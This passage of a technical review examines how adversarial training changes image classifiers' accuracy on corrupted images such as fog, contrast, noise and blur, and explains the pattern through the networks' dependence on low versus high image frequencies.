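| Digital | 79.2 | 82.6 | +3.4 | contrast |
| Weather | 86.3 | 85.8 | −0.5 | fog, brightness |

In the digital group, contrast loses 12.9 points, but pixelation gains 13.2, JPEG compression 10.9 and elastic transformation 2.5. The group average therefore rises, which hides the loss on contrast.

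By these figures, three groups improve and weather hardly changes. Within the weather group, the gains on snow and frost almost cancel the losses on fog and brightness, and the average falls by half a point. The claim that every group improves is therefore not quite right. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge the losses on fog and contrast elsewhere in the paper and list them in the appendix.

### Adversarial training on ImageNet

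Neither of the two papers behind the first CIFAR-10 results tested an adversarially trained network on ImageNet, so their ImageNet figures aren't evidence about adversarial training. On ImageNet, Ford and colleagues compared a standard network with one trained on Gaussian noise, and Yin and colleagues tested Gaussian augmentation, frequency filtering and AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image transformations.

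Rusak and colleagues tested three ImageNet networks that other researchers had adversarially trained. A ResNet-50 and a deeper ResNet-152 had ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training. The third, AlexNet, had "universal" adversarial training, in which the attacker must find one perturbation that works on many images instead of a new one for each. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities. "Std" is the standard network and "Adv" the adversarially trained one.

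| Corruption | ResNet-50 Std | ResNet-50 Adv | ResNet-152 Std | ResNet-152 Adv | AlexNet Std | AlexNet Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 | 35.2 | 11.4 | 20.1 |
| Shot noise | 27.0 | 19.1 | 34.3 | 34.4 | 10.6 | 19.1 |
| Impulse noise | 23.8 | 12.4 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 7.7 | 16.2 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 | 45.1 | 22.1 | 18.0 | 13.1 |
| Frosted glass blur | 26.8 | 30.8 | 32.8 | 31.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 |
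| Motion blur | 38.7 | 30.4 | 48.4 | 30.9 | 21.4 | 19.7 |
| Zoom blur | 36.2 | 31.4 | 40.5 | 32.0 | 20.2 | 19.2 |
| Snow | 32.5 | 24.4 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| Frost | 38.1 | 25.6 | 43.9 | 40.4 | 17.3 | 18.3 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 49.1 | 4.6 | 18.1 | 4.3 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 51.1 | 71.2 | 58.8 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 9.3 | 14.7 | 4.8 |
| Elastic transformation | 45.2 | 45.4 | 51.1 | 47.2 | 35.4 | 36.8 |
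| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | 50.5 | 54.1 | 28.2 | 42.3 |
| JPEG compression | 53.4 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 58.0 | 39.4 | 47.1 |
| Average | 39.2 | 29.1 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 21.1 | 22.2 |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on fog and contrast far more than it did on CIFAR-10. The standard ResNet-152 labels 49.1% of foggy pictures correctly, while the adversarially trained one labels 4.6% correctly. These two corruptions account for about half of the ten-point fall in average accuracy for each ResNet.

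Much of the other half probably reflects lower clean accuracy. Rusak and colleagues report that the standard ResNet-50 classified 75.2% of clean images correctly and the adversarially trained one 60.5%, a gap of 14.7 points. The gap is larger on only four corruptions. It is slightly larger on defocus blur and brightness, at about 17 points each, and much larger on contrast, at 31 points, and fog, at 40. As on CIFAR-10, most corruptions reduce the adversarially trained network's accuracy less than the standard network's, but fog and contrast reduce it much more.

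The gains mostly disappear on the ResNets. Robustness to noise, which improved most on CIFAR-10, falls on the ResNet-50 and stays the same or falls slightly on the ResNet-152. Robustness to blur also falls, apart from a small gain on glass blur for the ResNet-50. Pixelation is the only corruption on which all three networks improve. AlexNet comes closest to the CIFAR-10 pattern, with gains of more than eight points on each kind of noise and losses on fog, contrast and brightness.

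The ResNet-152 comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the adversarially trained version has an extra denoising layer. That layer seems unlikely to explain a 44-point loss on fog, especially since the other two networks also lose most of their accuracy on fog. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) reports that its adversarially trained networks also do well on noise and fail on fog and contrast.

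Rusak and colleagues see a contradiction with a 2019 paper by Kang and colleagues, who found that adversarial training helped against elastic and JPEG distortions on 100 ImageNet classes. There may be no contradiction, because according to Kireev and colleagues, an attacker chose the distortions in that paper to cause errors. A network could resist those distortions better than a standard network does without being any better at resisting randomly generated ones.

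### Does tuning the radius rescue ImageNet?

Tuning the radius seems to remove most of the harm on ImageNet, but it brings little of the benefit seen on CIFAR-10. Kireev and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth ImageNet class, because searching over radii on the full dataset would have taken too much computation.

| Training on ImageNet-100 | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
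|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial, best radius | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| ℓ2 adversarial, best radius | 86.3 | 48.4 |

On ImageNet-100, ℓ2 training raises accuracy on corrupted images by 0.9 points, compared with 8.8 on CIFAR-10. The gain comes entirely from the stronger corruptions. The ℓ2 network is 0.8 points less accurate than the standard one at severity 1, but 2.5 points more accurate at severity 5 (27.9% against 25.4%). Kireev's group reports no repeated runs on ImageNet-100, so a gain this small could be partly due to chance.

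The effect may be small because training at the best radius is very weak. Kireev and colleagues searched ℓ2 radii from 0.02 to 0.2 on ImageNet-100 and extended their searches until the best value was not at either end, so it was 0.05 or 0.1. An ImageNet-100 picture has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so a radius of 0.1, spread evenly, changes each value by a seventh as much as it would on CIFAR-10. Training this weak barely changes clean accuracy, and it may also do little for accuracy on corrupted pictures.

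A badly chosen radius could plausibly explain the ten-point loss that Rusak and colleagues found, but neither paper tested this directly. The experiments also differ in the number of classes, the networks and the training procedure. Kireev and colleagues break down their ImageNet-100 results by severity but not by corruption, so the small average gain could include losses on fog and contrast, as it does on CIFAR-10.

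Adversarial training also affected calibration differently on the two datasets. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Kireev and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training cut this gap from 16.6% to 10.8% with ℓ∞ perturbations and to 10.5% with ℓ2. On ImageNet-100-C, the gap widened from 10.0% to 12.4% with ℓ∞ and narrowed only to 9.4% with ℓ2.

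On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial training can fail to improve robustness even to noise. Ford and colleagues found that the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resisted small perturbations better but was no more robust to noise. Rusak and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were less accurate than standard ones on MNIST-C, the corrupted version of the dataset.

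### How JPEG storage affects ImageNet-C scores

All the ImageNet-C results above for adversarially trained networks use the public JPEG files. Compression affects results on noise most, so it could be masking gains on noise. Ford and colleagues tested the same Inception v3 networks, which have a different architecture from the ImageNet networks above, on both the public files and corruptions applied in memory. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over severities, for a standard network and one trained with Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.4.

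| Corruption | Standard, in memory | Standard, JPEG files | Noise-trained, in memory | Noise-trained, JPEG files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 36.6 | 67.5 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 34.3 | 67.5 | 38.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 34.7 | 66.4 | 37.7 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 31.1 | 43.4 | 32.9 |
| Frosted glass blur | 26.4 | 19.3 | 39.4 | 29.8 |

Noise training improves accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27.2 points when the corrupted images are kept in memory, but by only 3.7 points when they are stored as JPEG files. The network learned to handle independent changes to every pixel, and JPEG compression alters those changes enough to remove most of the improvement.

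Ford and colleagues' overall averages for the two versions, 45.0% in memory and 38.8% on the files for the standard network, aren't directly comparable. They cover different corruptions, because the team couldn't generate motion blur, snow or frost in memory. The rows above avoid this problem.

The JPEG compression of the public files might partly explain why adversarial training doesn't help the ResNets on ImageNet noise. But a network can still do much better on the compressed noise with suitable training. Rusak and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 added to half the images. Its accuracy on Gaussian noise in the same JPEG files rose from 29% to 58%. Settling the question for adversarial training would require testing the adversarially trained ResNets on both the compressed and uncompressed versions, and neither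 paper reports this comparison.

Compression of the stored image files is a poor explanation for the losses on fog and contrast. The two standard ResNets classify 46% to 49% of foggy pictures correctly from the same files. The adversarially trained ResNets also do well on the benchmark's own JPEG corruption, with 56% and 58% correct. The same losses appear on CIFAR-10-C, whose files are uncompressed.

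### Recent networks and large models

Recent comparisons of adversarially trained networks tend to report one average across all corruptions, so they don't show whether adversarial training still hurts performance on fog and contrast. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared seven adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10, including one of their own. They trained a Wide ResNet-34-10 three times with each method, using the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. With basic data augmentation, the six existing methods averaged between 75.9% and 76.7% on CIFAR-10-C, and the new method averaged 79.9%.

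Most of that difference matches the difference in clean accuracy. The existing methods got about 85% on clean images and the new one got 88.2%, and all seven methods lost between 8 and 9.5 points when the images were corrupted. Accuracy under attack was a worse predictor of accuracy on corrupted images. The existing method that did best under attack got 56.2% there and 76.7% on corrupted images. The new method got slightly less under attack, 55.4%, but did three points better on corrupted images. This fits Kireev and colleagues' finding that the network most robust to attacks need not be the best for corruptions.

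Sournac and colleagues don't include a standard network in their table, so it can't show whether any of the methods beats standard training. The nearest comparison is the standard Wide ResNet-28-10 of Kireev and colleagues, which got 75.6%. The networks and training differ, so it's doubtful that the two sets of results are comparable. If they are, most adversarial training at 8/255 still makes little difference to the average.

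Data augmentation can matter as much as the choice of method. One of the seven methods went from 76.0% to 81.4% on CIFAR-10-C when Sournac and colleagues switched from basic augmentation to AutoAugment. However, AutoAugment includes contrast and brightness changes similar to two of the test corruptions, so some of the gain may come from this overlap.

*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) also compares adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. It reports that its new method did better than the others at all five severities. Each figure is an average over 19 corruptions (the 15 test corruptions and the four extra ones), so the method could still do badly on an individual corruption such as fog.

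Larger studies of modern networks often don't test this pattern directly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, including vision transformers and models trained on pairs of images and text. They measured how often changing an image made a model misclassify it after getting the original right, averaged over ImageNet-C and five other kinds of change. Larger models failed less often, and the best, a large self-supervised model called DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3%.

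Despite its title, the paper gives little evidence about adversarial training as defined above. Its "adversarial fine-tuning" means training ResNet-50s on pictures overlaid with coloured geometric patterns, with no search for the worst small perturbation. The paper does show that scale and the choice of training data can make models much more robust without adversarial training. None of these recent papers shows whether vision transformers and image-text models would lose accuracy on fog and contrast if they were adversarially trained. The separate figures for fog and contrast above come from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks that are at least five years old, nearly all of them ResNets.

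## What does the Fourier analysis show?

Training on attacks or on Gaussian noise makes a CIFAR-10 network much less sensitive to high-frequency changes in a picture and more dependent on its low frequencies. Yin and colleagues proposed that this shift explains both the gains and the losses on CIFAR-10-C. A network that makes little use of fine detail does well when noise or blur ruins that detail, but badly when fog or low contrast alters the broad shading it depends on.

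The proposal assumes that fine detail is useful to a standard network. Yin and colleagues checked this by training and testing ImageNet networks on severely filtered pictures. A low-pass filter keeps only the lowest frequencies, and a high-pass filter keeps only the highest. The networks still labelled over 30% of pictures correctly when low-pass filtering had reduced them to blobs of colour, and 50% when high-pass filtering had left only detail that people can barely see. Both ends of the spectrum help to predict the label, so ordinary training doesn't penalise a network for using either.

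### The frequencies in each corruption

If the explanation is right, the corruptions that adversarial training helps with should change higher frequencies than the ones it makes models less robust to. For each corruption at severity 3, Yin and colleagues averaged the spectrum of the change it makes to CIFAR-10 images. Fog and contrast changed mainly low frequencies, while many of the blurs changed mainly high ones, since blurring removes detail.

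Gaussian noise has the same average energy at every frequency, so it counts as high-frequency only relative to natural images. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 frequencies per colour channel, and the 15-by-15 square of the lowest ones contains 225. About 78% of the noise energy therefore falls outside that square, whereas natural images have most of their energy near its centre.

The corruptions' spectra are roughly what the explanation requires. However, they describe only the images, so the other tests are needed to show how the networks respond.

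### Fourier heat maps

A Fourier heat map shows how often a network errs when a wave of a single frequency is added to its inputs. Yin and colleagues made one for each of their three CIFAR-10 networks (standard, Gaussian-augmented and adversarially trained) as follows:

1. Choose a frequency and build the striped wave U that contains only that frequency, scaled to an ℓ2 norm of 1.
2. Multiply the wave by 4 and add it to each colour channel of a test image, or subtract it, choosing the sign at random for each channel.
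3. Record the network's error rate on 1,000 randomly chosen test images altered in this way.
4. Colour the cell for that frequency by the error rate, and repeat for every other frequency.

A wave of norm 4 changes each pixel value by at most about 18% of the brightness range, so the stripes are plainly visible. Every wave has the same norm, so differences within a map come from the waves' frequency and direction.

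The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were far more accurate at high frequencies, but their maps had a smaller patch of low error at the centre, where the lowest frequencies are. Yin and colleagues call this weakness "subtle but distinct".

Some of the adversarially trained network's extra error at low frequencies would be there without any added wave. The heat maps plot the total error rate rather than the increase caused by the wave, and this network already makes more errors on clean images. The improvement at high frequencies is much better supported, because it appears despite the higher error on clean images.

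Yin and colleagues also made heat maps for ImageNet, using waves of norm 15.7 and the whole validation set. Gaussian augmentation again helped at high frequencies and hurt at low ones. The comparison did not include adversarial training.

Other studies measure the margin, which is how far an image can move in a given direction before the network changes its label. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affect robustness, reports that adversarial training greatly increases the margin against high-frequency perturbations but leaves networks more vulnerable to low-frequency ones.

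### Noise confined to a band

Yin and colleagues also tested noise that covered a band of frequencies, because real corruptions rarely consist of a single wave. They drew Gaussian noise for each colour channel, filtered it to keep only a square of low or high frequencies, and rescaled the result to an ℓ2 norm of 8, a typical change of a quarter of the brightness range at each pixel. The narrowest low band is a square three frequencies wide, so its noise contains only the nine lowest frequencies and looks like broad patches of light and dark.

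The standard network had less than half the error rate of either of the other two on this low-frequency noise, but the other two did far better on high-frequency noise.

The low-frequency result doesn't by itself show that adversarial training makes a network more sensitive to low-frequency noise. The standard network's error rate on that noise is less than half the adversarially trained network's, but on clean images it is already less than a third. The result is stronger evidence that Gaussian augmentation increases this sensitivity, because the noise-trained network's error rate is 1.7 times the standard network's on clean images and more than twice as high on the low-frequency noise.

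### Filters placed before the network

The tests so far compare networks that differ in more than their use of frequencies. Yin and colleagues came closer to a causal test by training otherwise ordinary networks behind a fixed filter that controlled which frequencies reached them. If a low-pass filter alone produces the losses on fog and contrast, depending on low frequencies is enough to cause them.

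The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities. The bottom row averages all 15 corruptions for CIFAR-10-C and 12 for ImageNet-C. Yin and colleagues applied the ImageNet-C corruptions in memory to avoid JPEG compression.

| Images | CIFAR-10: standard | CIFAR-10: low-pass | CIFAR-10: high-pass | ImageNet: standard | ImageNet: low-pass | ImageNet: high-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
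| Clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 90.0 | 92.8 | 69.8 | 62.1 | 69.2 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 | 42.9 | 48.9 | 38.4 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 60.0 | 36.2 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 37.4 |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.8 | 87.7 | 47.4 | 41.9 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 90.6 | 74.9 | 50.2 | 58.0 | 44.1 |
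| Pixelation | 73.2 | 91.6 | 62.3 | 58.3 | 67.9 | 52.4 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 84.1 | 64.0 | 66.3 | 56.9 | 63.9 |
| Average | 77.3 | 83.0 | 67.5 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 47.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the low-pass filter keeps the 15-by-15 square of lowest frequencies. It lowers accuracy by 8.1 points on fog and 13.1 on contrast, compared with 3.9 on clean images, and raises accuracy on noise and blur. The ImageNet filter is 45 frequencies wide out of 224, so it keeps 4% of them, and the results follow the same pattern. The one clear exception is JPEG compression, where low-pass filtering raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowers it on ImageNet.

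The low-pass filter result is the paper's best evidence that low-frequency dependence can produce the pattern. It doesn't prove that adversarial training works the same way, and the sizes of the gains suggest a difference. The filter adds 31 points on glass blur but only 7 on shot noise, while adversarial training added 23 and 15 in the same experiments. The filter can't remove low-frequency noise, but adversarial training seems to make the network tolerate some of that too.

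The high-pass results are less consistent. On CIFAR-10, a high-pass filter lowers accuracy by 14 points on shot noise but by only 1.9 on fog, slightly less than on clean images. On ImageNet, it raises accuracy by 7.4 points on fog and 4.6 on contrast, while lowering clean accuracy by 1.2. Yin and colleagues write that the filter lowers accuracy on every corruption, and most on the high-frequency ones, which is right for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet. The ImageNet gains fit the hypothesis better than the CIFAR-10 figures do.

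The ImageNet filter is also surprisingly weak. It keeps a 223 × 223 square of the 224 × 224 frequencies, removing less than 1% of them: the average level of each colour channel and all waves whose stripes run exactly horizontally or vertically. These include the lowest-frequency waves, which tend to be strong in photographs, but low-frequency diagonal waves pass through unchanged. The result shows that removing a few low-frequency components can help with fog, but it doesn't test a network that relies on fine detail alone.

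### Accuracy against high-frequency energy

Yin and colleagues also tried to put all the corruptions on one scale. For a corruption C and an image X, they measured the share of the change that lies at high frequencies:

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

H is a high-pass filter that keeps the 27-by-27 square of highest frequencies, or 71% of the grid. Noise spread evenly across frequencies would therefore score about 0.71. Lowering contrast scores much less because the change has the same mix of frequencies as the picture. In the row of pixels that darkens evenly from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, only a fifth of the change is at the high frequency.

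They averaged this share over images and severities, plotted each network's change in accuracy on each corruption against the average, and fitted a straight line. The line rises for Gaussian augmentation, adversarial training and the low-pass filter, so these networks tend to gain more accuracy over the standard one on corruptions with a greater share of high-frequency energy. With the high-pass filter, accuracy falls most on the high-frequency corruptions.

 

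These lines are weak evidence because each is fitted to only 15 points. Part of the slope also comes from the standard network's scores, which leave little room for improvement on brightness but a lot on noise. Any method that made accuracy more even across corruptions would tend to produce a rising line, whatever its effect on frequencies.

### Shifting the frequency bias with a penalty

Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, changed which frequencies a network uses by altering its training instead of filtering its inputs. They worked with the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which PGD also follows. If this gradient is mostly low-frequency, broad shading influences the network's output most.

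To turn this into a score, they took the Fourier transform of the gradient and multiplied the strengths M of its frequencies together, each raised to a power α:

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{low}}=\prod_i M_i^{\alpha_i}$$

The strength of each frequency is raised to a power, and the results are multiplied together. The powers fall in equal steps from 1 at the lowest frequency to −1 at the highest, so with only two frequencies, the score would be the strength of the lower one divided by the strength of the higher one. For images, the score is the sum of such products over the rows and columns of the frequency grid. Rewarding a high score during training pushes the network towards low frequencies, and penalising it pushes the network towards high ones.

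Chan and colleagues applied both pushes to an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks at the usual radius of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Images | Pushed towards high frequencies | No push | Pushed towards low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.2 | 84.8 | 79.9 |
| Fog | 67.2 | 63.0 | 56.6 |
| Contrast | 50.9 | 44.1 | 42.0 |
| Frosted glass blur | 66.3 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
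| Gaussian noise | 62.9 | 69.4 | 76.6 |

Accuracy on every corruption in the table changes in the direction the frequency explanation predicts. But the effect of the push towards low frequencies is hard to interpret, because the push changed more than the frequency bias. Without it, the network had learned to resist only one-step attacks, and PGD cut its accuracy to almost zero. With it, accuracy under PGD was 46.3%. Clean accuracy also fell by 4.9 points, which could account for most of the 6.4-point loss on fog and all of the loss on contrast.

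The opposite intervention gives a cleaner comparison. Accuracy fell slightly on clean images but rose by 4 points on fog and 7 on contrast. However, the reported spread is about 4 points for fog and 5 to 7 for Gaussian noise, which is as large as the changes.

Chan and colleagues also tried biasing a network slightly towards low frequencies without adversarial training. Accuracy on images with Gaussian noise rose from 48.7% to 54.3%, while accuracy on clean and foggy images hardly changed and accuracy on the contrast corruption fell by 1.7 points. A small shift towards low frequencies can apparently improve robustness to noise without much loss of accuracy on fog.

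### The spectra of adversarial perturbations

An attack searches for changes that raise the loss, so the perturbations it finds also show where a network is weak. Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every CIFAR-10 test image and averaged the spectra of the perturbations that caused errors. Perturbations against the standard network were spread about evenly across all frequencies, so they were high-frequency compared with natural images. Those against the adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies, much like natural images.

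Yin and colleagues explain why filtering out high frequencies should fail as a defence. The first of these results can suggest such a filter, and researchers have proposed JPEG compression several times for this reason. But the heat map from Yin and colleagues shows that the standard network errs on waves of almost any frequency, so an attacker who knows about the filter can look for a perturbation among the frequencies that survive it. The spectrum of one attack's perturbations shows only the errors that attack exploited, and the network may make many more at other frequencies.

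Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They trained one 18-layer ResNet on ordinary images, one on images that kept only a 16-by-16 square of low frequencies, and one on adversarially attacked images. They then measured accuracy on clean images filtered to different widths, and on unfiltered images under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent.

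| Training | Clean, width 8 | Clean, width 16 | Clean, unfiltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.9 | 46.7 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Low-pass images | 45.3 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial | 57.8 | 78.6 | 82.0 | 51.7 |

The network trained on low-pass images barely uses high frequencies, yet PGD attacks still succeed against it almost every time, mainly with low-frequency perturbations. Reliance on low frequencies therefore can't explain why an adversarially trained network resists attack, even if it explains the network's performance on foggy images.

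The same table gives some of the most direct evidence for the dependence. Removing three quarters of the frequencies lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 3.4 points and the standard network's by 47.7. At width 8, which leaves only a sixteenth of the frequencies, the adversarially trained network is the most accurate of the three, although it is the least accurate on unfiltered images. The dependence is weaker on Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide. Removing three quarters of the frequencies from those images lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 14.5 points, compared with 42.1 for the standard network.

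### Differences between datasets

Later work showed that adversarial training does not always move perturbations from high frequencies to low ones. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) compared CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. They used the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, to find which perturbation frequencies most affected a network's output.

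On CIFAR-10, Maiya and colleagues saw the expected shift from high to low frequencies. On the other two datasets, the standard networks were already most affected at low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training only concentrated the effect further. The difference between datasets remained when they used another architecture, shrank the images, or measured attacks in ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞.

Another experiment confined each attack to a single frequency. On CIFAR-10, the standard network was most vulnerable to high-frequency attacks, and the adversarially trained one to low-frequency attacks. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, adversarial training improved robustness across the frequency spectrum but left the ranking of frequencies by how much damage they did much the same.

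An experiment by Maiya and colleagues suggests why CIFAR-10 is unusual. When they removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Apparently, networks trained on CIFAR-10 can classify images from fine detail when most low frequencies are missing, unlike those trained on ImageNet.

The adversarially trained ImageNet ResNets that Rusak and colleagues tested lost far more accuracy on fog than the CIFAR-10 networks did, even though adversarial training seems to shift the spectrum less on ImageNet. The accuracy and spectrum results come from different networks, but they make it doubtful that a larger shift predicts a larger loss. Resistance to small low-frequency attacks evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to fog, which is a much larger change.

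Huang, Lin and colleagues explain the variation between datasets by saying that attacks concentrate on the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive. In their heat maps, standard CIFAR-10 networks were sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while standard Tiny ImageNet networks were much more sensitive to low ones. The perturbations that damaged each network most followed the same pattern.

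### Convolutional networks and transformers

Architecture also matters. The networks above are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and weighs every patch against the others. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked four convolutional networks and three transformers, then passed the attacked images through low-pass filters of increasing width.

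When the images contained only the lowest frequencies, the convolutional networks did almost as well on attacked images as on clean ones. As the filter passed higher frequencies, their accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, so the damage came from the middle and high frequencies. The transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at low frequencies.

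Chen and colleagues also exchanged frequencies between clean and attacked images. The attacked image's middle and high frequencies caused most of the errors in a standard ResNet-18, while its low and middle frequencies caused most of them in an adversarially trained one. Attacks thus affect a standard transformer through similar frequencies to an adversarially trained convolutional network, though the transformer lacks that network's robustness. Chen and colleagues didn't test fog or contrast, so the similarity may not extend to common corruptions.

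They recommend filtering out the middle and high frequencies to make convolutional networks less vulnerable. Their evidence for this is weak, because they computed the attacks without accounting for the filter. An attacker who accounted for it could concentrate on the frequencies that remain. Even against attacks that ignored the filter, filtering restored accuracy to only about 40%.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compared PGD perturbations for standard and adversarially trained models, using networks on CIFAR-10 and vision transformers on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training again reduced the share of high frequencies. The standard ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than the standard CIFAR-10 network, in line with the earlier work on datasets. It relied more on middle frequencies than the adversarially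 trained transformer. Huang and colleagues rescaled each spectrum to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison shows which frequencies dominate each network's perturbations but not how sensitive the networks are relative to each other.

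## Why would adversarial training make a model rely on low frequencies?

The likely reason is that high-frequency patterns in natural images are faint. A small perturbation can erase or reverse a faint pattern, even one that predicts the label well, but it barely changes a strong one. Training against such perturbations therefore makes a network rely less on faint patterns and more on strong ones, which in photographs are mostly low-frequency.

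In the row of four pixels that darkens evenly (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2), the slow pattern has an ℓ2 length of 0.4 and the fast pattern has a length of 0.2. A perturbation of length 0.2 can cancel the fast pattern but only halve the slow one. A perturbation of length 0.3 can reverse the fast pattern at half its original strength, but it would still leave a quarter of the slow pattern.

In ordinary training, a network can use a faint pattern as well as a strong one by giving it a large weight. Under attack, faint patterns are less useful because the large weight also amplifies the perturbation.

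### A two-feature example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a classifier uses two features of each picture to choose between two classes. The low-frequency feature averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The high-frequency feature averages +0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier using either feature alone would misclassify 2.3% of clean pictures, because each class average lies two standard deviations from zero. The features are equally informative and differ only in size.

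The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and chooses the class by the sign of the total. Write w for the two weights, μ for the averages (2, 0.2) and Σ for the matrix with the variances 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal. In the positive class, the total averages w·μ and has a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). The worst perturbation of ℓ2 length ε points directly against the weights and lowers the total by ε‖w‖. The error rate is the chance that the total falls below zero:

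$$\Phi\left(-\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\right)$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and the other class has the same error rate by symmetry.

On clean pictures, the best weight for each feature is its average divided by its variance. This gives weights of 2 and 20, or (1, 10) after rescaling. For ε = 0.2, the weights that minimise the formula are about (1, 1.6). The table compares the two classifiers. "Noise" adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features, and "low shift" moves the low feature by 1.5 towards the other class.

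| Pictures | Standard (1, 10): average ÷ spread | Error | Robust (1, 1.6): average ÷ spread | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.00 ÷ 1.41 | 0.2% | 2.32 ÷ 1.01 | 1.1% |
| Attacked, ε = 0.2 | 1.99 ÷ 1.41 | 8.0% | 1.94 ÷ 1.01 | 2.8% |
| Noise | 4.00 ÷ 5.22 | 22% | 2.32 ÷ 1.38 | 4.7% |
| Low shift | 2.50 ÷ 1.41 | 3.9% | 0.82 ÷ 1.01 | 21% |

The attack on the standard classifier acts almost entirely on the high feature, lowering its average from 0.2 to 0.001. The low feature's average falls only from 2 to 1.98. Training against attacks reduces the weight on the high feature until the weights are 1 for the low feature and 1.6 for the high one. The attack then lowers the averages to 1.89 and 0.03. Dividing these by the variances gives 1.89 and 3.0, which is the same 1 to 1.6 ratio, so neither the classifier nor the attack can be improved while the other stays fixed.

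This change of weights makes the robust classifier better on noise but worse when the low feature shifts. The standard classifier multiplies noise in the high feature by 10, while the robust one multiplies it by 1.6. The standard classifier gets half of its average total of 4 from each feature, so a shift of 1.5 in the low feature removes 38% of the total. The robust classifier gets 2 of its average total of 2.32 from the low feature, and the same shift removes 65%. The robust classifier also makes more errors on clean data because it relies less on the high feature, which is useful.

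Gaussian augmentation has the same effect here. Training on noise with a standard deviation of about 0.24 would produce the same weights as training on attacks with ε = 0.2.

Unlike the fog in the example, real fog isn't aimed at the wrong class. If the low feature rose by 1.5 in every picture, one class would move towards the boundary and the other away from it, and the errors would be 1.9% for the standard classifier and 10.5% for the robust one. The example also can't explain the loss on low contrast, because multiplying both features by the same factor never changes the sign of the total. And a deep network isn't limited to two fixed features and a straight boundary, so experiments are needed to show whether it behaves like this.

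### Frequency or signal strength?

The arithmetic doesn't depend on frequency, so if the high-frequency feature were the strong one, adversarial training would move weight to high frequencies instead. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, tested something close to this on real networks.

They measured margins, using an attack called DeepFool that looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the label. They confined it to one small block of frequencies at a time, from the lowest to the highest. For a linear classifier, the margin of a picture x within a set of directions S has an exact formula:

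$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|P_S(w)\|}$$

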